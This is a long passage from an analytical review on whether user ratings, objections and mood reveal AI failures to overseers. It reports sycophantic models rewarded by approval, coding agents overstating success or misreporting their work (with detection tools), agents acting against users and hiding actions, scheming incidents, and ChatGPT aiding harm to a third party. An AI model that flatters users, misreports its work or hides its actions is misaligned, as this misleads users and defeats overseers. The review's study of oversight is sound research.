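Experienced software developers can evaluate the work an AI tool helps them produce, and they have a stake in it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the AI evaluation organisation METR tested whether such developers could tell how AI affected their speed. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

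The slowdown finding is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, which began in August 2025. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits, though both margins of error included no change. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part so they wouldn't have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

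Tools have improved further since then. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so it doesn't show how fast they would have worked without one.

The gap between what developers believed and what was measured matters more here than whether they sped up or slowed down. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their speed-up a much more robust finding than the slowdown. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer from the trial found the result plausible for the tasks and tools it covered, and admitted that it had made them less confident in their feeling of being faster now.

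It is unknown whether developers still misjudge their speed by as much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared such beliefs with measurements of the same people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR also looked at public work by two respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on more than one question, and was confident that both had overstated it.

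These developers were wrong about speed, but they may have judged the quality of their code perfectly well. They had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI, because they could not observe it. A user who says an assistant "saved me hours" is making the same guess, so that statement deserves less weight than a statement that the program now runs.

### Rewarding approval

Users may also approve of an answer because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants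 rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Those answers also left them more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

OpenAI ran into this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

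The thumbs-up ratings may well have accurately recorded what users liked. The trouble came from using them as a goal, because a model can earn approval by flattering people as well as by helping them. OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, but they could plausibly have contributed. Liang and colleagues found something similar with their shopping chatbot, whose high ratings fell once buyers learned what they had bought.

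An overseer can run into the same difficulty without training on ratings. A company that tests many versions of an agent and releases the one that satisfies people most is still selecting for approval. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore advise pairing any satisfaction score with a check of the outcome. That would not have been simple for ChatGPT, since many of its conversations have no database to inspect. In that case, the expert testers' unease was one of the few available signs that something was wrong.

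### When satisfaction is the right measure

Some conversations have no goal beyond the user's experience. If someone asks for a silly poem and enjoys it, the conversation has succeeded, and a judge who finds the poem weak only differs in taste. Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of experience. The user is also a better source here than an outside reader, since readers in the study by Ma and colleagues often misidentified users' feelings.

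Even as a measure of experience, a rating depends partly on who gives it. In *GAUGE*, the simulated shopper's average satisfaction ranged from 3.5 to 5.4 out of 7 across six customer personalities. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but the two groups' satisfaction differed by 1.2 points. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) found a similar effect of personal history when they surveyed AI chat users, recruited mainly through online technology communities. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had switched to it from a competitor. Among users who leave ratings, a drop in one person's ratings over time is therefore easier to interpret than a difference between two people.

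Many conversations have both an emotional purpose and a practical one. A person who talks to a chatbot after a quarrel with a friend may want to feel better, and a rating can show whether that happened. They may also want to keep the friendship, but participants in the conflict experiment gave higher ratings to answers that made them less willing to repair the relationship. Asking the user again a week later would be more informative, although they might still not know what a franker answer would have achieved.

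The airline customer who thanked the assistant for her morning flight wanted courteous service and a seat on a particular flight. Her rating is the best available evidence of whether the service was courteous. The airline would learn more about the booking by showing her the departure time now in its database and asking whether it is the one she wanted.

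## How often do users notice a failure and say so?

An overseer learns of a failure from a user only if the user notices it, reacts to it, and does so somewhere the overseer will look. Each step loses evidence. Suppose users notice 60% of failures, object in the conversation to half of those, and send a rating or complaint about a tenth of the failures they object to. The overseer would then receive reports of 3% of failures. An overseer that searches conversations for objections doesn't need users to send a rating or complaint, but still depends on them to notice the failure and object to it.

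### Noticing

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of the public, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Spotting a particular mistake is harder than knowing that mistakes happen. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they already knew. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found, with a small and specialised group of participants, that fluent language and citations could hide factual errors from the people evaluating an answer.

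Users also miss some kinds of bad behaviour more than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 participants compared manipulative replies with neutral ones and recognised the manipulation in 83% of 374 comparisons, but they recognised excessive flattery only half the time. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not clearly do better. Ordinary users have no neutral reply to compare with, so they probably notice less.

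### Failures with no visible reaction

In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Potts and Sudhof estimated how often users don't react to a failure. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. A Claude Sonnet model read 168,563 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 and labelled each with whichever of 28 tags applied. One tag, goal failure, meant that ChatGPT had not done what the user asked.

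The labelling model tagged 29,640 conversations, or 18%, as goal failures. Potts and Sudhof called a failure visible if the conversation also had a tag for an overt sign of trouble, such as an explicit correction. Only 6,582 failures met that test, so 78% were invisible.

They sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, or archetypes, and a conversation could fit more than one. Drift was the most common, followed by the confidence trap. The airline examples here are invented.

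| Archetype | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The reply strays from what the user asked. | Asked for one flight's baggage limit, the assistant writes a packing guide. |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false or unverified as fact. | It gives the wrong departure time, and the customer plans around it. |
| Silent mismatch | The model misreads the request but gives a plausible answer. | Asked to correct a misspelt name, it explains how to transfer the ticket. |
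| Death spiral | The conversation repeats itself without progress. | The customer keeps asking for an aisle seat and keeps getting the same list of window seats. |
| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts itself without acknowledging it. | It calls a fare refundable, then non-refundable. |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the request unmet. | It offers only a link to the home page, and the customer writes nothing more. |
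| Partial recovery | The model fixes only part of the problem. | It corrects the outbound flight but leaves the return on the wrong day. |
| Mystery failure | The goal was not met, and no other tag explains why. | It drafts a complaint letter that the customer can't use, with no identifiable error. |

### What the 78% measures

Users who show no overt reaction may still have noticed the problem. In one published example, a user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model answered Baltimore. When the user asked for the number, the model gave 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, which had 492, and finally asked which city had the most homicides. This time the model answered Chicago. The study classifies the conversation as an invisible failure, but the user may have asked about Chicago because they doubted the first answer. The customer in the death spiral,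 who keeps asking for an aisle seat, has very likely noticed the failure.

In 63.5% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so the conversation could not include a reaction to the reply. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 78% to 54.7%. If all the visible failures were in the longer conversations, their counts imply that about two-thirds of the invisible failures came from single-message conversations. They point out that most failures in the longer conversations were still invisible, and that single-message conversations matter because they are so common. An overseer lacks the evidence whether the user overlooked a failure or noticed it and didn't reply, but the 78% doesn't measure the share of failures that users overlook.

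The figure also depends on a language model's judgment of what counts as a failure. Potts and Sudhof tuned the labels against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand. Each of them then read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis and judged the labels to be high quality. However, they don't report how often the labels matched those of people who labelled the conversations independently. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked about 1,000 of the failures, it confirmed 93%, but two models from the same company may share a standard that users don't. That check also couldn't find failures the first model had missed.

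What counts as a failure can be debatable. In one case, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a staff learning group. The model didn't ask about grade level or subject, and its directions were generic and too long. This was counted as a failure, though the teacher may have cut a sentence and used the rest.

Missed user reactions would raise the measured invisible share. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested GPT-4o-mini on full conversations, and the model found only 36% of the user messages that people had marked as feedback. The Claude model is much stronger and probably misses fewer. But Potts and Sudhof designed their tags to be left off in doubtful cases, so some faint complaints may not have been recorded.

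These problems affect the comparison between subjects less. Among the ten most common subjects, only software development had a much higher rate of visible failures than expected. Potts and Sudhof suggest that people using the model for software development are often experts and can check the result, which fits what the interviewees said about noticing errors on familiar subjects.

### Misunderstandings at the start

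Some failures begin when the model guesses what an unclear request means. In the Opus recheck, 79% of failures involved a model answering when it could have asked for missing information. Opus also predicted that the behaviour in 94% of the failures would persist in a more capable model. This is one model's forecast, based on conversations with GPT-4-era systems, and it would be better to test it on recent systems.

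Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. They used GPT-4o-mini to label messages in WildChat, in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in a crowdsourced collection where a person played the assistant. The AI models clarified in only 2% of their messages, the same rate as the human assistants, while the AI models' users clarified in 6%.

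The AI models wrote more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Corrections and restated requests made up about 23% of user messages to a model and 7% of those to a human assistant. The conversations were not closely matched, so different tasks may explain part of the gap.

A correction or restatement early in a conversation predicted more of them. In WildChat, users corrected or restated something at 12% of their first opportunities to respond. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of being another. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. The first misunderstanding need not have caused the second, since a difficult request or a persistent user could produce both. Even so, reviewers can use an early correction as a simple signal to read the rest of a conversation.

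Users may also react in a different conversation. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or restating a request from the previous 30 minutes. A reviewer who read only the earlier session would see a user leave without complaint. Linking sessions by user would recover some of this evidence, but the company would have to track who wrote what.

### Why users who notice stay silent

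Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they did when a chatbot went wrong. Many repeated or rephrased the request. Others started a new chat, tried another model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves. Some knew the answer was wrong but struggled to explain why. Four of the five inexperienced participants didn't know they could give feedback. The sample is too small to show how common each of these is, but most of these responses would leave an overseer little evidence of the failure.

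Users may not report a failure because they can't say exactly what should change, but a complaint can help even without a correction. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, a model fixed 91% of the errors when model-written feedback pointed out the problem but didn't give the correction, and 82% when it received no feedback.

### Who pushes back

The users who object are not a random sample. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up to the invisible-failures study, examined 20,969 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, after two large groups of unusual conversations were excluded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency (how skilfully they worked with the model) in each conversation. Three other models helped label the failures, which could now be visible, invisible or mixed.

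| | Highest fluency | Lowest fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 14 | 21 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the published rates. An overseer who counted visible failures would find about 13 times as many in the most fluent conversations as in the least fluent, although the overall failure rate was less than three times as high. The least fluent conversations would look nearly trouble-free, despite having more invisible failures.

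Fluent users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Task complexity averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale in the most fluent conversations and 1.5 in the least fluent. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity, conversation length and subject, greater fluency predicted more success. A team whose product attracts skilled users with difficult work could therefore receive more complaints than a team with a worse product and less demanding users.

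The link between fluency and visible failures comes partly from how the labels were defined. The labelling model counted refining an answer over several messages as a sign of fluency, and passively accepting it as a sign of the opposite. Users who object are therefore more likely to be rated fluent, and the statistical adjustment doesn't remove that overlap. The ratings also describe behaviour in a single conversation, so the same person could be rated fluent in one and passive in another. A test of skill taken before the conversations would give a cleaner result. The warning about complaint counts still holds, because users who question answers leave more evidence than users who accept them.

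### How little reaches the company

Ratings capture only a small part of what users express. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. By comparison, a language model classified about 7% of turns as negative in tone and 1% as positive.

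Those ratings came from only about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the developers can't have rated anything. Nam and colleagues do not report how the developers who left ratings differed from the rest, but they found that developers whose messages were more negative in the first weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant later (a correlation of 0.15). If dissatisfied users leave, later feedback comes increasingly from people who were content to stay. The sample had already excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests.

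Estimates of how often users give feedback in their messages depend on what counts as feedback. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found it in under 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found it in more than half of users' later messages, but it counted rephrased requests, and most of its 109 conversations came from a collection already known to contain feedback. Studies also treat pasted error messages differently. Nam and colleagues removed them before judging a message's tone, so they would not count a developer who pasted an error without comment as unhappy. Potts and Sudhof tag such messages as explicit corrections.

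Companies can collect much more feedback when they make giving it part of the work. In a trial described in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 participants submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations. They gave it once per completed analysis, and an analysis could span several conversations, so 96 out of 111 is not quite a response rate. Few companies could ask this much of people using a consumer product. But when Sharma and colleagues added feedback aids to a chatbot, 20 participants gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

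### When the warning never arrives

Software can also detect an error without anyone hearing about it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner summaries. At least 28 times, an error signal existed in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days.

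In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the software saved the resulting error messages in place of research notes. A language model then turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant delivered as a routine summary. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had no such crisis. In another incident, an evening summary failed because a service had used up its free quota. Three layers of software each dropped part of the explanation, so the owner received only a generic error code.

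A person reading the output eventually caught about 70% of these silent failures, while the automated tests kept passing. That is a much higher rate than WildChat suggests for users, but Wu built and ran the system he was using. He knew what a good summary looked like and could investigate a bad one himself, so the failures he noticed didn't go unreported. The cases also exclude failures that the tests caught early and failures that nobody has found yet. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user, with no coding allowed, and he kept finding more problems this way than the automated checks did.

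## What turns up when users contradict a model's report?

Programmers who use coding agents are well placed to contradict an agent's report because they can run the program minutes after the agent says it works. The agent software often saves the whole session, so researchers can compare the agent's claim, the programmer's objection and the tool calls. Two studies have done this with real sessions, and they come closest to directly testing whether disagreement exposes failures.

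### Failures found through developers' objections

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, gathered 20,574 sessions that developers had made public. More than a quarter came from a collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns revealed by the developer correcting the agent or objecting to its actions. They left out faults that developers fixed without comment.

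GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third. For every breakdown, it described what the developer wanted, what the agent did and how the developer responded, and it had to quote the supporting messages. This produced 29,896 candidate breakdowns.

Many of GPT-5.4's candidate descriptions were wrong. In a sample of 100, the researchers found that the model had criticised agents for conduct that hadn't bothered the developer and blamed them for failures that couldn't be confirmed from the log. They ran a second pass in which the model checked each description against its own quotations and rejected those without support. Of the candidates, 16,118 (53.9%) passed. The most common reason for rejection, at 35.68%, was that the model had accused an agent of not doing something it may have done through tool calls missing from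 the chat log.

The second pass needed detailed instructions. When the researchers tested it without the list of reasons for rejection, it kept 74% of the candidates instead of 56%, and 27 of the 30 extra ones they examined were false positives. A model searching transcripts for failures evidently finds too many unless it has to tie each one to specific evidence.

Two experts then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine. This precision figure shows that the method recognises breakdowns as Tang and colleagues define them, but it doesn't measure how often the objecting developers were right. The definition depends on the developer's reaction, and the instructions for the second pass treat an explicit objection as strong support for keeping a record. The collection could therefore include cases where a developer wrongly insisted that a working feature was broken.

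Of the 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. Only broken instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column, which showed that the agent's report was wrong.

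Other objections exposed failures without showing that the report was false. One developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Calling this feature "pagination" is defensible, so the developer's confusion was the best sign that the agent had built the wrong thing.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers are doing the work of containing agents' mistakes before the damage spreads. That is plausible, but the 2.99% does not measure how often agents correct themselves, because an episode in which the agent repaired its own mistake before anyone objected would rarely have entered the collection.

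The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of episodes per user message fell. However, the rise was not statistically significant within either code-editor sessions or command-line sessions. Misreporting made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and most command-line sessions came late in the period. Part of the rise may therefore reflect a change in the tools developers used.

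An objection is also a reason to check the next session in the same project. A session had a 52% chance of containing an episode if the project's previous session contained one, compared with 34% if it didn't. Difficult projects and demanding developers could explain some of the difference, but a reviewer can use the pattern without knowing its cause.

### Reports that agents took back

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined a narrower set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Its researchers started from 1,221 of the annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

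An agent under pressure may retract a true claim, so the researchers also checked each disputed claim against the record. They could identify what was wrong with 339 of the 395. They could not settle the other 56 from the record, even though the user and the agent had ended up agreeing.

In one case, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and said this would ensure they existed before the rest of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread its code and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each one began with a comment. The agent had edited the program as it said, so checking whether it had made the changes it described would not have revealed the problem. The fault was already in the code, but nobody had a reason to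 look for it until the developer restarted the server.

The researchers sorted the 339 claims into four categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fitted more than one.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the finished work to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent said the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. It had added four, which made ten. |
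| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said its fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. |

Overclaiming also occurs outside benchmark tasks. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work but claimed more than the work established. In the largest group of overstated successes, 110 of 235, the agent claimed that something was complete or correct throughout when a required part was missing or still faulty.

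The shares describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted, which may differ from the errors agents make. A developer soon finds out that a promised feature doesn't work, but a wrong explanation of why a bug occurred may never cause visible trouble, especially if the bug is gone. So overstated success could easily make up less than 69.3% of all false or unsupported claims.

Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude gaps when the user was reading, testing or typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Without the initial objections, the figure was still 31%.

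The false report caused only part of this harm. The agent would have needed time to fix the missing database tables even if it had warned the developer that they might still be missing. An honest report would have saved the developer the time spent relying on the false one and some of the irritation. The study did not try to separate the effects of the false report from those of the unfinished work.

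### Checking reports without an objection

The same researchers sampled SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each, whether or not anyone had challenged it. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record supported, so an assurance could count even if it later proved correct. The rate would be much lower under a stricter standard. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

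The random sample suggests that users leave many unfaithful claims unchallenged. Tang and colleagues found roughly 3,600 episodes of misreporting across 20,574 sessions, so fewer than 18% of those sessions can have contained one. The rate was twice as high in the random sample, even though it covered only one report per session. The gap is large even considering that the two studies used different standards and only partly the same sessions, and that developers have little reason to dispute a small exaggeration.

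*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* does not report how many of the 162 unfaithful reports drew an objection, or how many of the other 273 did. Those two counts would have given the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of developers' objections. Cases selected because someone objected can't provide either number, because they leave out failures that nobody objected to and don't show how often developers object to sound work.

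The researchers also built FaithDetector, which checks a report against the record without using the user's later messages. It uses GPT-6 Astra to identify the checkable claims, search the preceding conversation and tool calls for evidence, and give a verdict with supporting excerpts. The four categories above guide the search. The researchers compared FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra given only the request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both methods used the same reports and records, and the test covered 2,356 claims.

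| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged (sensitivity) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged (false-alarm rate) | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |

One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the error, while the simple request turned up nothing clearly wrong. One of FaithDetector's false alarms was about a claim that installing some packages had generated a particular file. It flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file was there. But the file had been absent before the installation, the installation succeeded, and generating the file is a normal side effect.

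These results are impressive, but the test left out claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the record, as well as any the annotators had not listed. The annotations may also share some of the detector's errors. The figures are rates per claim, so a long report with many sound claims is more likely to trigger a false alarm.

If FaithDetector works nearly as well elsewhere, an overseer with a complete record may not need users' objections to find most false or unsupported reports. The objections would still add information missing from the record, as in the earlier case of the plugin that hung when the user started it. FaithDetector also couldn't detect that the developer who asked for pagination wanted separate pages.

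### How reliable is an objection?

In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, so treating every objection as an alarm would leave a lot to review. Yet an LLM judge gave 87.5% of all SWE-chat sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100, and human annotators gave similar ratings to a sample of 100 sessions. The collection may miss sessions that developers abandoned, which would make agents look more successful than they were. But much of the pushback was probably ordinary steering by developers with firm views on how to do the work.

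The count also depends on what qualifies as pushback. Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, partly because they counted only breakdowns that had impeded the developer's progress and could group several objections into one episode. "Use a shorter name" and "the server still crashes" are both corrections, but only the second contradicts a claim that the server works. An overseer who separated reports of failure from other corrections would have fewer conversations to read, and a larger share of them would probably contain false claims of success.

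A better test of pushback as a warning sign would include conversations in which the assistant was right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides a rough version of this test using 1,777 WildChat conversations. In each, the user stated a position, the assistant clearly disagreed with it or endorsed it, and the user replied. One language model identified pushback in the replies, and an LLM judge decided whether the assistant's position was correct.

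| Assistant's reply | Pushback when the assistant was judged correct | Pushback when it was judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

After a disagreement, users pushed back on about 24% of the assistant's incorrect replies and about 19% of its correct ones, so pushback was a poor indicator of whether the assistant was wrong. Users objected much more often when the assistant disagreed with them, whether or not it was correct. These figures may understate how useful pushback is, because the two judges Huang compared agreed only moderately about correctness. When the second judge labelled about 150 of the disagreements, the pushback rates were 27% for incorrect replies and 14% for correct ones, which is a weak signal but a more useful one.

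These disputes were about positions users had brought to the conversation. Someone who has just watched a program crash has better grounds for objecting, so developers' pushback is probably more reliable, though nobody has measured it in the same way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also gives a small example of this difference. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing a model until it made something up, while another dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

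Experiments with simulated users may make users' objections look like a much better detector of errors than they are. Huang had a GPT model write the user's next message in the same conversations. After the assistant disagreed with the user, the simulated user pushed back 21% of the time when the assistant was judged correct and 49% when it was judged incorrect. After an endorsement, the figures were 16% and 58%. In one conversation, the user had claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant endorsed part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, but the simulated user pointed out the flaw in it, even though it was supposed to play someone who believed it.

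Some users post their complaints publicly, where people outside the AI companies can read them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts containing screenshots of AI conversations or links to them. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction, in more than 183,000 transcripts between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

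More talk about scheming therefore cannot explain the increase alone, but wider use of agents could account for some of it. Like the coding episodes, these cases are known because a user noticed something and complained. They can show that a kind of behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but not how often.

Users may never complain about an agent that hides its actions well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from their logs, so the logs could still have revealed actions that the user did not report.

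### Starting from a change in mood

OpenAI has tried a search that doesn't depend on the user objecting. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then consider whether ChatGPT had done anything that might explain the change. Conversations with signs of worsening mood were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

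If violations are rare, most conversations contain no violations even at double the rate, and Sheahan does not give the underlying rates. OpenAI's method uses worsening sentiment to direct the reasoning model, which does most of the reading.

In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request didn't make clear whether to delete only some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported, with surprise and annoyance, that it had deleted all their data. Without the user's reaction, a reviewer who saw only the request and the code might have thought the macro did what the user wanted.

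Some of the other examples were direct contradictions. A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was, and ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and identified a different earthquake. The user questioned the answer several times, but ChatGPT kept replying that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In another conversation, it repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background. When the user asked for the result several hours later, ChatGPT eventually admitted it could not do the work.

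Worsening sentiment is much weaker evidence than either of those complaints, because the user isn't deliberately describing what happened. They may be upset about the problem they came to discuss, or annoyed by a correct refusal. The reasoning model has to explain why sentiment worsened, and Sheahan did not test its explanations by rerunning conversations with ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

The user's complaint and the model's diagnosis can also be quite different. One user was frustrated because prompts kept failing to get past a content filter after ChatGPT had guaranteed they would work. The user wanted working prompts, while the reasoning model's diagnosis was that ChatGPT had guaranteed a result it could not predict and had wasted the user's time.

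More capable models were better at this kind of search. On a test set that combined real conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-5 found more of the problems than OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models and judged their severity more accurately. Current models are stronger still and may well recognise subtler reactions, but they can't learn much from a user who stopped writing before showing any.

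### Harm to people outside the conversation

A conversation can harm someone else without the user or the model objecting to it. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user who was interested in a girl wanted help making her cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly forceful tactics. The search flagged the conversation because the user became anxious about whether the girl would reply. ChatGPT had broken a rule against negativity towards individuals. That rule exists to protect people like the girl, who wasn't in the conversation and couldn't complain about it.

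Another user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message requesting a gift card from someone. ChatGPT had earlier advised against asking for money, but it polished the appeal anyway. The request resembled a common type of romance scam. The search found it only because the messages described the user's distress, which the reasoning model interpreted as a worsening mood. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". If a cheerful user had asked for the same message and thanked ChatGPT for it, neither account would have given an overseer a reason to look.

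Coding agents can create similar risks for people who later use the software. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers had saved to their projects. When an agent had written more than 99% of the code, the scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Yet users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session, so an overseer who watched only for objections would have missed the difference. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

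## How does each side's account change the other's?

A second account helps an overseer only to the extent that it isn't a copy of the first. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent wrote in its log that three items were in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. If an overseer had asked the participant what was in the cart, the answer would have matched the log because the participant had got it from there.

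Models copy users too. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked four models to predict how unfinished conversations would end, with and without a suggested answer from the user. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by 18 to 42. These models are old, but the pattern shows that a model's agreement can be weak evidence that the user is right, because a model that follows the user will agree with a mistaken user almost as readily as with a well-informed one.

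### Challenging a correct answer

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested what models do when someone objects to an answer. They asked 14 models 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history, then sent scripted challenges that gave no evidence, such as "That's completely false." About 96% of the original answers to factual questions were correct, so models seldom had a good reason to change them.

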